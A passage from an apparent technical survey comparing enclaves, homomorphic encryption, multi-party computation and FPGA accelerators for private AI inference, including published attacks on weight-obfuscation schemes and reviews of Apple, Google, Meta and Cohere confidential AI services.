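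| Xu and colleagues, adaptive | U280, 300 MHz | 793 | 50.1 ms | 1.31 s |

With the standard method, the 2026 design bootstraps no faster than FAB did on the same card three years earlier, so nearly all the improvement comes from the new algorithm, KLSS. It is puzzling that KLSS made bootstrapping 1.8 times faster overall, because it made a single key switch only about 1.3 times faster at the highest level, where it should help most.

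Xu and colleagues ran their design on a real card, but their times leave out PCIe transfers. The omission matters much less than it would for Allam and colleagues' circuit, because the card receives the encrypted image once and returns one result. A 24 MiB ciphertext would take a millisecond or two to send. The two versions of ResNet-20 are not identical, but 1.31 seconds compared with 190.8 shows how much a design gains by keeping the whole computation on the card. However, engineers build such a design around particular parameters and algorithms, so changing them can require new circuits.

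FAME tackles the harder problem of multiplying two matrices that are both encrypted. An AI company would need this to hide its weights from the server, and so would anyone training on encrypted data. FAME takes one limb through all the rotations before moving to the next limb, whereas the usual method finishes each rotation for all limbs before starting another. This cuts the memory needed for the main step to about 29 megabytes.

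With this design, multiplying two encrypted 160 × 160 matrices takes about three seconds, 1,337 times faster than the best CPU version. Across 12 combinations of matrix shape and encryption parameters, the speedup averaged 221 times. The FPGA times were simulated from the finished circuit layout for a U280, not measured on the card. Xu, Kannan and Prasanna wrote the CPU versions themselves, using published methods and the Python library Pyfhel, and ran them on a 32-core server. Part of the speedup comes from the new order of operations, which they say would also suit CPUs and GPUs.

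The experiments did not include a whole network, and a language model would still be far too slow to be practical. Applying one 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix to 160 tokens would take 26 × 26 = 676 multiplications of this size, or about 34 minutes. An 8-billion-parameter Llama has 32 layers, each with several matrices at least that wide.

### Encrypting data on the user's side

The user also has to encrypt the data before the server can start. In CKKS, this takes an inverse Fourier transform, which packs the data into a polynomial, and an NTT for each prime, as well as scaling, rounding and adding errors. In *A Combined Streaming FPGA Architecture for Client-Side CKKS Encoding and Encryption*, Kurina, Pasca and colleagues (2026) built a circuit that does the Fourier transform once and then handles six primes in parallel. It has two NTT units for each prime, one for the message and one for the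 secret key.

On an Agilex 7 card in a workstation, the circuit produced 5,143 ciphertexts per second, compared with 113 for the CPU. Each ciphertext used a polynomial of 8,192 coefficients and held up to 4,096 numbers. The timing includes transfers to and from the card but not the preparation of random numbers and other inputs.

The CPU figure is for one worker running SEAL-Embedded, software designed to save memory on small devices. The workstation's Xeon has 18 cores, and using all of them could reduce the gap from 45-fold to about 2.5-fold. Software could also transform the secret key once and store the result, since the key does not change between messages.

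The FPGA would save little time for encrypted language models. A prompt of 128 tokens with 4,096 numbers each would fill 128 of these ciphertexts, which would take the single CPU worker 1.1 seconds and the FPGA 25 milliseconds. Themis, the CKKS system described earlier, then needs 366 seconds to process such a prompt. Themis also needs larger polynomials that support bootstrapping. *ABC-FHE* (2025), a design for a custom client chip, handles polynomials of that size, but its reported 1,112-fold speedup over a desktop CPU comes from a model of the chip.

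CKKS is hard to use on small battery-powered devices because its ciphertexts are large and slow to make. In hybrid homomorphic encryption, the device instead encrypts its data with an ordinary secret-key cipher, which barely increases the data's size, and sends the cipher's key under homomorphic encryption. The server then runs the cipher's decryption under homomorphic encryption, which converts the data to homomorphic ciphertexts without revealing it. AES would be slow here because it relies on table lookups, so designers have created ciphers such as Pasta that use only a few successive multiplications.

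In *HHEML*, Chan, Yang and colleagues (2025) implemented the Pasta cipher on a PYNQ-Z2, a small development board that drew 1.5 watts. Adding a second generator for the cipher's random-looking stream halved the time to encrypt an MNIST image, from 3.1 to 1.55 milliseconds. The client's work took 6.9 milliseconds including transfers, compared with 356 in software.

The server, an ordinary laptop processor, then took 9,397.5 seconds to convert the ciphertext and 54.9 seconds to run the network. The FPGA saved about a third of a second out of more than two and a half hours. Chan and colleagues' figures show that the server is the main bottleneck, although they conclude that it is the client. The FPGA could still be useful where a device's battery or network connection matters more than response time.

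### GPUs, simulated chips and Intel's Heracles

The FPGA papers often compare their designs with a CPU or the old V100 GPU. Kim and colleagues list newer results, which make the U280 look much slower:

| Hardware | Basis | Bootstrapping | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U280 FPGA, Xu and colleagues | Run on a card | 50.1 ms | 1,310 ms |
| B200 GPU, cited by Kim and colleagues | Run on a GPU | 14.0 ms | 472 ms |
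| CraterLake | Simulated chip | 6.33 ms | 321 ms, different version |
| ARK | Simulated chip | 3.56 ms | 125 ms |
| SHARP | Simulated chip | 3.12 ms | 99 ms |
| WHET, Kim and colleagues | Simulated chip | 0.915 ms | 38.7 ms |

The ResNet-20 times are a better guide than the bootstrapping times, which are harder to compare because the U280 design leaves 23 levels for further computation and WHET leaves nine. On ResNet-20, the B200 is 2.8 times faster than the FPGA, and WHET would be 34 times faster than the FPGA.

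The simulated WHET chip would run mostly at 1 gigahertz, more than three times the U280's clock speed, with over twice the memory bandwidth and 184 MiB of on-chip memory. ARK, also simulated, would have 588 MiB, taking up more than half of the chip. Kim and colleagues also changed the algorithms, dividing bootstrapping's first large matrix product into smaller steps that need fewer temporary ciphertexts and compressing constants that contain repeated values. These changes and a new buffer cut memory traffic per bootstrapping from 1.93 to 0.71 GiB.

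Nobody has built these four chips, so their speed, area and power are estimates. Intel has built its own chip, Heracles, with an area of 197 square millimetres, and demonstrated it at a conference in February 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it* reports that Heracles performed basic homomorphic operations 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Xeon.

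That range covers individual operations, and the V80 results show that the gain for a whole network can be much smaller. The range also depends on how many of the Xeon's cores were in use, since a comparison with one core could inflate the ratio by up to 24 times. All About Industries' *Intel shows functional FHE accelerator for calculations on encrypted data* reports that Intel had announced no specific commercial plans for Heracles. Until it or a rival goes on sale, customers who want faster homomorphic encryption have to choose between GPUs and FPGAs.

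### Where FPGAs still have an advantage

A GPU is the better choice for most servers because it is faster and can adopt new algorithms through software alone, but an FPGA may use less energy. At maximum rated power, one ResNet-20 inference would use roughly 300 joules on the U280 FPGA (about 225 watts) and 470 joules on the B200 GPU (about 1,000 watts). These are calculated upper limits that exclude the host computer. WHET's estimated power implies about 5 joules per inference, so a custom chip would remove the FPGA's energy advantage.

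Unlike a custom chip, an FPGA can be reconfigured after it has gone on sale. Xu and colleagues almost halved bootstrapping time by adding wider multipliers for KLSS to a card already on the market. A chip with only 32-bit multipliers could not have gained as much from the same idea. FPGAs are therefore useful for testing algorithms before a company commits to making a chip. They also suit small devices that need a fixed encryption circuit but sell too few units to justify a custom one.

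With language models, memory would limit the cards as much as arithmetic. The largest networks in these FPGA studies classify small images, while the encoded weights of Llama-3-8B take hundreds of gigabytes. Even at the 18.8 gigabytes per second that Allam and colleagues reached over PCIe, sending 300 gigabytes to a card would take 16 seconds for every pass through the model. An FPGA could instead receive the weights in their ordinary 16-gigabyte form and encode them as needed. Encoding uses the same Fourier and number-theoretic transforms as Kurina and colleagues' client circuit, but nobody appears to have tried this with a language model.

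## The approaches compared on the same task, and combined

No published study appears to have run a current language model both in a GPU enclave and with cryptographic methods on the same hardware. In smaller comparisons, GPU enclaves clearly have the lowest overhead, while cryptographic methods are tens to tens of thousands of times slower than unprotected computation. Researchers have also combined enclaves with ordinary GPUs, but attackers have broken many of the designs meant to hide a model's weights.

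### Measurements on the same models

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) compared several methods with neural-network inference inside an SGX enclave. An ordinary GPU was at least 50 times faster than the enclave. Gazelle, which combines homomorphic encryption with multi-party computation, was at least 1,000 times slower than the enclave, and so at least 50,000 times slower than the GPU. Enclaves and cryptographic methods have both improved since then. *Computation Capabilities of Server-Side Trusted Execution Environments* (Popescu, 2025) reviews enclaves and four cryptographic methods but relies on published results.

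The most controlled comparison of cryptographic methods is *Beyond Latency* by Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026). They tested CKKS and two versions of multi-party computation, one using digit-by-digit comparison and the other using function secret sharing, on NVIDIA A6000 GPUs. They ran both parties on one machine and calculated the network delays from the number and size of the messages.

These are the times in seconds for one input, including preparation. The long-distance connections have a round trip of 70 milliseconds.

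| Method | ResNet-20, local, 1 GB/s | ResNet-20, long distance, 1 GB/s | BERT-Base, local, 1 GB/s | BERT-Base, long distance, 1 GB/s | BERT-Base, long distance, 70 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit-by-digit comparison | 0.074 | 14 | 9.1 | 187 | 243 |
| Function secret sharing | 0.21 | 7.1 | 24 | 55 | 301 |
| Homomorphic encryption | 1.7 | 1.7 | 149 (estimate) | 149 (estimate) | 149 (estimate) |

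The differences between networks imply that BERT-Base needs about 2,500 rounds of messages with digit-by-digit comparison and 450 with function secret sharing. But function secret sharing sends about 18 gigabytes per text, nearly all of it single-use keys, compared with about 4 gigabytes for digit-by-digit comparison. Sending those 18 gigabytes costs about 37 cents at the $0.02 per gigabyte that Huang and colleagues assume for fast connections. Homomorphic encryption would need about 15 cents of GPU time.

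Homomorphic encryption seems to be the fastest method for BERT-Base on the slowest connection, at 149 seconds, but that figure is probably too low. One layer needed an estimated 112 gigabytes of memory, more than the GPU had, so Huang and colleagues extrapolated from a smaller layer. They also used NEXUS, whose published times excluded the time spent rearranging data between steps. THOR's complete run took 602 seconds on an A100. At that speed, homomorphic encryption would be slower than both kinds of multi-party computation on every connection in the study.

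Multi-party computation has a further advantage when users can wait, because many inputs can share each round of messages. With batches of 128 texts on the 1 GB/s long-distance connection, digit-by-digit comparison processed 0.14 texts per second, 20 times the estimated rate for homomorphic encryption. Huang and colleagues did not batch the homomorphic runs because a single input already used most of the GPU's memory.

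Combining the two methods gives intermediate times. Yu and colleagues' OptiPrime took 14.6 seconds for ResNet-50 with an Alveo U55C FPGA. Huang and colleagues estimated 164 seconds for homomorphic encryption alone. They measured 2.5 to 59 seconds for digit-by-digit comparison on all but their fastest local network.

### Five approaches in one table

ResNet-20, a small image classifier, allows a rough comparison of all five approaches. The slowdowns below are for one image and assume that an unprotected GPU takes 1 millisecond, because the studies give no baseline. The GPU enclave's slowdown is also an estimate, based on confidential mode adding 12 microseconds to each of roughly 70 GPU commands, or 0.84 milliseconds in total. A CUDA graph would remove most of that delay. For FPGA enclaves, the nearest measurement is of ShEF running LeNet, relative to the same FPGA without protection.

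| Approach | Slowdown | Memory growth | Network traffic | Accuracy loss | User data hidden from operator | Weights hidden from operator | Correctness checked | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU enclave | 1.0–1.8× | 0.7 GB reserved on a B200 | Almost unchanged | None | Yes | Yes | Yes, through attestation | CPU and GPU makers, authors of the approved software, people with physical access |
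| FPGA enclave | 2.3–3.8× | 0.4–25% for tags | Almost unchanged | None | Yes | Yes | Yes, with attestation and tags | FPGA maker and circuit developer |
| Homomorphic encryption, GPU | 1,700× | 28 GB used, about 5 GB at minimum | Tens of MB, plus keys once | 0.2–0.4 points on BERT-Base | Yes | No | No | Nobody for privacy, the server for a correct answer |
| Homomorphic encryption, FPGA | 1,300× | About 35 MB per evaluation key | Tens of MB, plus keys once | Not reported | Yes | No | No | Nobody for privacy, the server for a correct answer |
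| Multi-party computation | 34–14,000× | 0.9 GB of GPU memory, or 3.6 GB of CPU memory with function secret sharing | 40–170 MB | Negligible | Yes, if the servers don't collude | Yes, if the weights are also secret-shared | Not in the usual version | Both servers, plus a dealer for function secret sharing |

The rows use different chips and software, so small differences between them mean little. For example, homomorphic encryption isn't necessarily faster on an FPGA than on a GPU, since the FPGA here is compared with an A6000, and a B200 takes only 0.47 seconds. The table also understates the throughput lost to cryptography, because an unprotected GPU can classify many small images at once.

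The range of slowdowns for multi-party computation mostly reflects differences in the network connection. Keeping the slowdown to 34-fold requires a very fast local connection, which servers run by separate companies would rarely have. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports that the CrypTen software made inference roughly 50 to 200 times slower on a laptop, even without network delays.

The gap between enclaves and homomorphic encryption is wider for language models. Chrapek and colleagues measured throughput losses of 4–8% on a confidential H100, while Themis ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama roughly 20,000 to 40,000 times slower than normal.

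Ordinary homomorphic inference hides the hospital's record from the server but leaves the weights readable, so the AI company must own the server or trust the cloud company not to copy the model. If the weights were encrypted too, they would have to be under the same key as the record so that the two could be multiplied. A hospital that alone held that key could decrypt any weights it obtained.

### Sending masked work to an ordinary GPU

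If no confidential GPU is available, a CPU enclave can send the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary GPU without revealing the user's data. Tramèr and Boneh's Slalom does this by adding a random mask to the input of each matrix product. Suppose the input is (3, 5), the weights are (2, 4), and arithmetic is modulo 100. The correct answer is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26.

1. Before the input arrives, the enclave picks the mask (70, 20) and multiplies it by the weights: 70 × 2 + 20 × 4 = 220, which is 20 modulo 100.
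2. The enclave adds the mask to the input and sends (73, 25) to the GPU.
3. The GPU computes 73 × 2 + 25 × 4 = 246, which is 46 modulo 100.
4. The enclave subtracts 20 and gets 26.

The pair (73, 25) reveals nothing about the input, because any input could have produced it with a suitable mask. The enclave applies the activation function itself and uses a new mask for the next layer. It can also use a random test to check each product the GPU returns. In a 50-layer network, a wrong result has less than a 1 in 22 billion chance of going undetected.

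Tramèr and Boneh ran VGG16 with both masking and checking 10.7 times faster than in the enclave alone. By their own estimate of GPU speed, this is still more than four times slower than an unprotected GPU. This speedup also excludes step 1, in which the enclave does as much multiplication as it later avoids. Slalom therefore suits only services with quiet periods to prepare masks. It also assumes that the GPU's owner may see the weights.

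Slalom does not work for training because the weights change after every batch, which makes the prepared products useless. DarKnight, a 2021 system, avoids preparing products by mixing several inputs with random noise and sending the mixtures to different GPUs. The enclave then solves linear equations to separate the results. DarKnight adds the assumption that the GPUs' operators do not pool what they receive.

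Other systems use masks to protect weights on a customer's own device. TransLinkGuard shuffles the weights and keeps their true order in the enclave. The enclave reorders the data to match before the GPU uses it, and a mask hides the reordering. Preparing a new mask for every matrix multiplication is slow. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, measured a 187-second wait for the first token from a Llama-3 8B model with a 128-token prompt. The wait fell to 3.61 seconds when the enclave made its masks by mixing ten stored ones in random proportions.

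This shortcut makes the masks predictable. If the only stored mask were (1, 2), the second number in every mask would be twice the first. An attacker could double the first masked value and subtract the second to cancel the mask. With ten stored masks, the attacker sends the enclave a few more than ten all-zero inputs, and the enclave returns only masks. The attacker learns from these which pattern to filter out, then finds the shuffled order by sending one more input for each position.

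Saini and colleagues recovered one layer's order in about 6.2 minutes, and storing more masks lengthened the attack only in proportion to their number. The copied model was as accurate as the original and ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected model. They tested the attack on a simulation of the protocol, and it requires an attacker who can choose the enclave's inputs. A similar weakness in two other systems, Soter and TSQP, lets an attacker who controls the GPU identify the enclave's test queries, return correct results for them and falsify all others.

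### Shielding only part of a model

An enclave can also save time by holding only part of a model. Designers have shielded the first layers, the last layers, randomly chosen layers or the largest weights, assuming that the exposed part is of little use to a thief. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *No Privacy Left Outside*. Their attacker copied the exposed weights into a public model like the one the owner had fine-tuned, then trained the result on the protected model's answers to a small number of questions.

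Models stolen from partially shielded models were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as those stolen from a fully shielded model. With no shielding they were 4.24 times as accurate, so partial shielding removed little of the attacker's advantage. Zhang and colleagues explain that fine-tuning spreads private information through all the weights, where it is hard to separate afterwards. Their alternative, TEESlice, divides the model before training. A public model stays unchanged outside the enclave, and only small pieces added inside the enclave learn from private data. In their tests, TEESlice was as secure as shielding the whole model, with less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier partial designs and no loss of accuracy. It requires a suitable public model and assumes that the device reveals only the final label.

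Other designs disguise the weights before giving them to the GPU. A completely random mask would hide them well but save no time. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that removing the mask's effect would take the enclave as much work as computing the original product. Designers therefore use disguises whose effects take less work to remove, such as reordering the columns of a weight matrix or multiplying each column by a secret number.

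These disguises preserve each column's direction. Doubling (3, 4) gives (6, 8), which points the same way, so an attacker can match it to a similar column in the public model. ArrowMatch, a 2025 attack, used this to undo the disguises in several designs. Its creators proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which also adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each column.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) broke ArrowCloak by analysing all the columns together, which revealed the shared vector. The attack needed no queries to the protected model. The rebuilt text and image classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.4–99.5% of inputs. Using 512 secret vectors instead of one reduced agreement to 48% on one task, but required more work inside the enclave.

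Zhou and colleagues then broke ArrowCloak and two other recent designs with a single method. They also added new disguises that mix rows and columns. On average, these reduced the thief's accuracy to that of someone who could only query the model. But they tested the disguises only against their existing attack, without adapting it, and do not claim general security. All these matching attacks need a related public model, so they would not work in the same way on a model trained from scratch.

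### Enclaves inside cryptographic protocols

An enclave can also take over a slow part of a cryptographic protocol. *Meeting in the Middle* (2026) cites a proposal to support homomorphic encryption with "light trusted computing assistance". For example, an enclave with the hospital's secret key could replace bootstrapping by decrypting and re-encrypting a ciphertext that has run out of levels. Even if this took no time, MOAI would be at most 3.8 times faster, because bootstrapping takes 74% of its GPU time. Themis would gain only about 25%. Anyone who broke the enclave could take the key and read the hospital's records. If the hospital accepts that risk, Slalom's masks can protect the same matrix products with far less computation.

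In function secret sharing, enclaves could replace the dealer that distributes keys. An enclave on each server would generate the keys from a common random seed and release only its own server's half of the keys. This could avoid sending about 17 gigabytes of keys for each BERT-Base inference. But an operator who broke the enclave on one server would obtain both halves and could read the user's data without the other server's help.

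An AI company could instead run an entire homomorphic server inside an enclave. This would save no time, but it would hide the weights from the cloud company while the hospital's data stayed encrypted. If an attack such as TEE.fail broke the enclave, the AI company could lose its weights, but the hospital's data would still be encrypted.

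## What deployed services show

By the end of 2026, Apple, Google and Meta were running AI features for phone users inside enclaves, and smaller companies were renting confidential GPUs to offer similar services. Homomorphic encryption was also in commercial use, but for database lookups rather than language models. No commercial AI service appears to use an FPGA enclave or an FPGA engine for homomorphic encryption.

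### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's devices use Private Cloud Compute for requests that are too demanding for their own chips. Apple promises that these servers keep no user data after answering, that nobody has privileged access to a running server, and that an attacker cannot single out one user. The service began in 2024 on Apple's own chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, it expanded in June 2026 to Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs that support confidential computing. NVIDIA identifies these GPUs as Blackwell models.

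Before sending anything, an Apple device checks that the server is running software listed in a public log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac download the programs in each release, check that the log is consistent, and run the software in a virtual machine. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), an outside researcher used these tools to find a serious flaw, for which Apple paid $150,000. Attestation would not have revealed the flaw, because it was in software Apple had approved.

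On Google Cloud, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every machine in the service. For components that could leak user data, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from different vendors, so a key stolen from one Intel processor, as in the TEE.fail attack, should not be enough to impersonate a server. Google Cloud says the host software is open source.

Users still have to trust Apple's judgement, because its devices accept any software that Apple has signed and logged. They also depend on outsiders to notice if a published release is malicious. In June, Apple said the Google Cloud version would gradually get its full protections over the summer, and an updated security guide would follow later in the year. Apple has commissioned an independent audit, but only of the controls over how it sets up its servers.

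### Google's Private AI Compute

Google runs its Gemini models on personal data, such as messages and screen contents, in a service called Private AI Compute. Google promises in *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) that user data is "not available to anyone other than the user, including Google". The CPU servers use AMD SEV-SNP. The models run on Google's TPUs, on machines where administrators cannot log in and run commands.

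The security company NCC Group reviewed the system for Google and reached a weaker conclusion. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) explain that the phone encrypts data to a fixed public key without checking the hardware's attestation report itself. Google's key store uses the matching private key only for servers approved by another Google system, which checks the report. Google could make that system approve a server that copies user data. The reviewers therefore found strong protection against rogue employees, but not against Google acting as an organisation. Their review took 100 person-days and did not cover AMD's enclave platform.

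At launch, Google published only hashes of its server programs and planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence later. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google has since published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Phones will be able to check that the software is authentic before sending data.

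Google also plans to let the service keep context from earlier sessions, whereas it currently erases everything when a task ends. The context would be stored encrypted, with the keys held only on the user's devices, and an enclave would decrypt it temporarily to answer a request. A successful attack on the enclave would then do more harm, because the attacker could read months of stored context instead of a single request.

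### Meta's Private Processing

Meta uses Private Processing to summarise WhatsApp messages and suggest replies without making the messages available to Meta or WhatsApp. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), updated in October 2026, describes AMD SEV-SNP servers with H100 GPUs. The phone checks AMD's signature on a fresh attestation report and requires a minimum firmware version. It also checks for a Cloudflare signature showing that Meta has logged the software. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address from Meta.

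Researchers Meta considers eligible can inspect the programs, but the model weights and system prompts stay private. Cloudflare keeps a simple list rather than a hash tree, so outsiders must trust Cloudflare not to rewrite old entries. Users can export a report of what their phone sent and which software handled it.

Meta turns off the persistent KV cache, which prevents one customer from guessing another's prompt by timing replies. But some data leaves the enclave by design. If a question needs current information, the model writes a web search query and sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. Each query is limited to 100 characters, and users can turn search off.

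Meta acknowledges that the H100 does not encrypt its memory or its NVLink traffic. It argues that NVLink is too fast to tap easily and that nobody sells equipment for doing so. The lack of commercial equipment is weak protection, since Chuang and colleagues built a tap for server memory from secondhand parts. Meta also excludes attacks on attestation from its threat model because it says they would require help from a hardware vendor. But the Fabricked attack let a host forge AMD's attestation reports without such help. Meta requires a minimum firmware version, which can block attacks of this kind that AMD has patched, but not unpatched ones.

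Before launch, WhatsApp's Private Processing had serious flaws in the software around the enclave. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from a 12-week review, eight of them high-severity. One issue was that attestation did not guarantee freshness, so an attacker might have passed off an old attestation report as new. In the current design, the phone sends a random number that must appear in the report. CyberInsider reports that Meta fixed most of the issues before launch.

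### Services built on rented confidential GPUs

Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs. The customer has to build the service and decide what software its users should accept. One such customer is sol pbc, a small company that runs a model on Azure for users of its journal app whose own computers are too weak to run it. In *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026), the company describes both its checks and its known gaps.

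The app verifies the GPU's evidence and the processor's report, which is a signed record of what the machine booted. The expected values are built into the open-source app, so the company cannot change them without releasing a new version. If any check fails, the app sends nothing.

The server does not promptly clear its cache of recent prompts, and its picture cache does not separate users. The company controls every key that signs its public records. The attestation evidence does not show who owns the machine or where it is, which is the weakness that chip certificates such as TEE Anchor address. In November 2026, the company replaced a server image that had two known security flaws, but kept the old image running while users updated their apps. A user's app could therefore pass every check and still connect to the flawed image.

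Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added confidential computing to its Model Vault service in September 2026. Each customer gets a separate deployment on an Intel or AMD confidential virtual machine with NVIDIA GPUs. A Cohere director says that every answer comes with an attestation report (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*). Kerner could not establish whether the system checks the hardware for every request or only when the machine starts. Cohere plans to publish its serving software so that auditors can look for code that logs or exports data. Until then, customers can confirm which program is running but must trust Cohere about what it does.

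| Service | Processors | Record of approved software | Access to the software | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple chips, or Intel CPUs with NVIDIA GPUs | Public log | Public downloads, promised for the Google Cloud version too | Audit of server setup, plus paid bug reports |
| Google Private AI Compute | AMD CPUs and Google TPUs | Public record | Auditors, with wider access planned | NCC Group, then a further audit in 2026 |
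| Meta Private Processing | AMD CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs | Log kept by Cloudflare | Eligible researchers | Trail of Bits and NCC Group |
| Cohere Model Vault | Intel or AMD CPUs with NVIDIA GPUs | Reference values registered with Intel | Publication planned | None reported |
| sol pbc | AMD CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs | The company's own signed records | Public build recipe | None yet |

The reviews differ in scope, so a service with more reported flaws is not necessarily less secure. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), for example, covers WhatsApp's message summaries, only one of the features that now use Meta's system.

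### Prices and what adoption shows

Operators rarely publish how much confidential computing adds to the price of an AI service. Apple, Google and Meta do not appear to have published their costs. Cohere told Kerner that it charges Model Vault customers nothing extra for it. Even without a surcharge, customers who pay by the hour can pay more per token if protection reduces throughput. If throughput falls by 8%, for example, each token costs about 9% more on a fully loaded machine.

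These companies run enclaves for consumer products, which shows that they can bear the cost, at least for the features they have moved into enclaves. Adoption isn't evidence that the protection holds, since companies may adopt enclaves to reassure customers or meet regulations. The audits are better evidence of security, but they cover only particular versions and leave out parts of the system, such as the AMD platform in Google's case.

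### Homomorphic encryption for lookups

Apple has used homomorphic encryption on iPhones since 2024. *Combining Machine Learning and Homomorphic Encryption in the Apple Ecosystem* (2024) describes a feature that recognises landmarks in photos. The phone runs a small neural network that turns part of a photo into a list of numbers, then encrypts the list. The server compares the list, still encrypted, with those of known landmarks and returns encrypted scores. The phone decrypts the scores and picks the best match. Apple uses a related method to look up information about an incoming caller without revealing the phone number to the server.

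These lookups take far less computation than running a language model. Comparing a list of 128 numbers with 10,000 landmarks would take the server about 1.3 million multiplications. An 8-billion-parameter Llama needs about 8 billion for each token, or roughly a trillion for a 128-token prompt, which is about 800,000 times as many as the lookup. The lookup also avoids the slowest parts of encrypted inference. The server performs so few operations in sequence that it does not have to bootstrap, and the phone runs the neural network before encrypting anything.

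In their review of Google's service, Anderson and colleagues judged both homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation infeasible for AI inference. Themis takes about six minutes for a short prompt, which supports this judgement for any service that has to answer within seconds.

### What FPGA clouds offer

Amazon's F2 service, generally available since December 2024, rents FPGAs that customers can load with their own circuits. Etim and colleagues also mention VMAccel, which supplies storage drives with built-in FPGAs. An AI company could use such a service to run an accelerator or a homomorphic encryption engine, but it would have to design the circuit itself.

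Amazon's F2 FPGA instances are not enclaves, because Amazon's shell still handles the customer's data. No cloud company appears to have adopted the boot process that a design like ShEF needs. Faster GPUs probably limit demand for FPGA accelerators for homomorphic encryption.

### Protecting model weights

The large consumer services provide little evidence about protecting model weights from a machine's operator. Google and Meta own both the models and the servers, so they use enclaves to protect users' data. Apple's use of Google Cloud is more relevant because Apple's models run on another company's machines. But Google helped build those models, and Apple's public promises concern user data.

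Laboratories and security researchers have recommended for several years that enclaves be used to protect model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists confidential computing among its main recommendations, as a way to protect weights during use. OpenAI's *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) proposed keeping weights encrypted until they reach a GPU whose identity has been verified. Anthropic has sketched a similar design but relies on its compute providers for part of the protection.

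Vendors have begun to sell products for confidential AI. Gillin (2026), in *Vast Data launches confidential computing service for sensitive workloads*, describes DataEnclave, which companies can install in their own data centres. The vendor says an AI developer and its customer each keep their own encryption keys, so the developer's base weights and the customer's fine-tuned weights can run together without either side seeing the other's. The launch did not include an independent test of these claims.

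In November 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx, which pairs its accelerators with AMD processors to protect data and weights while they are in use. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that selected customers will be able to install it in their own data centres. An AI company could place its weights on a customer's premises, but the customer would have unlimited physical access to the machine, making attacks on the memory bus a serious concern. Google has not yet published key security details.

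No leading laboratory appears to have said publicly that it keeps the weights of its strongest models inside enclaves whenever they are in use. Anthropic's 2025 announcement of its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards instead emphasised requiring two people to approve sensitive access and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because weights are very large files, such a limit gives defenders time to notice a theft. The limit does not require an enclave, but it works only if whoever administers the network enforces it.
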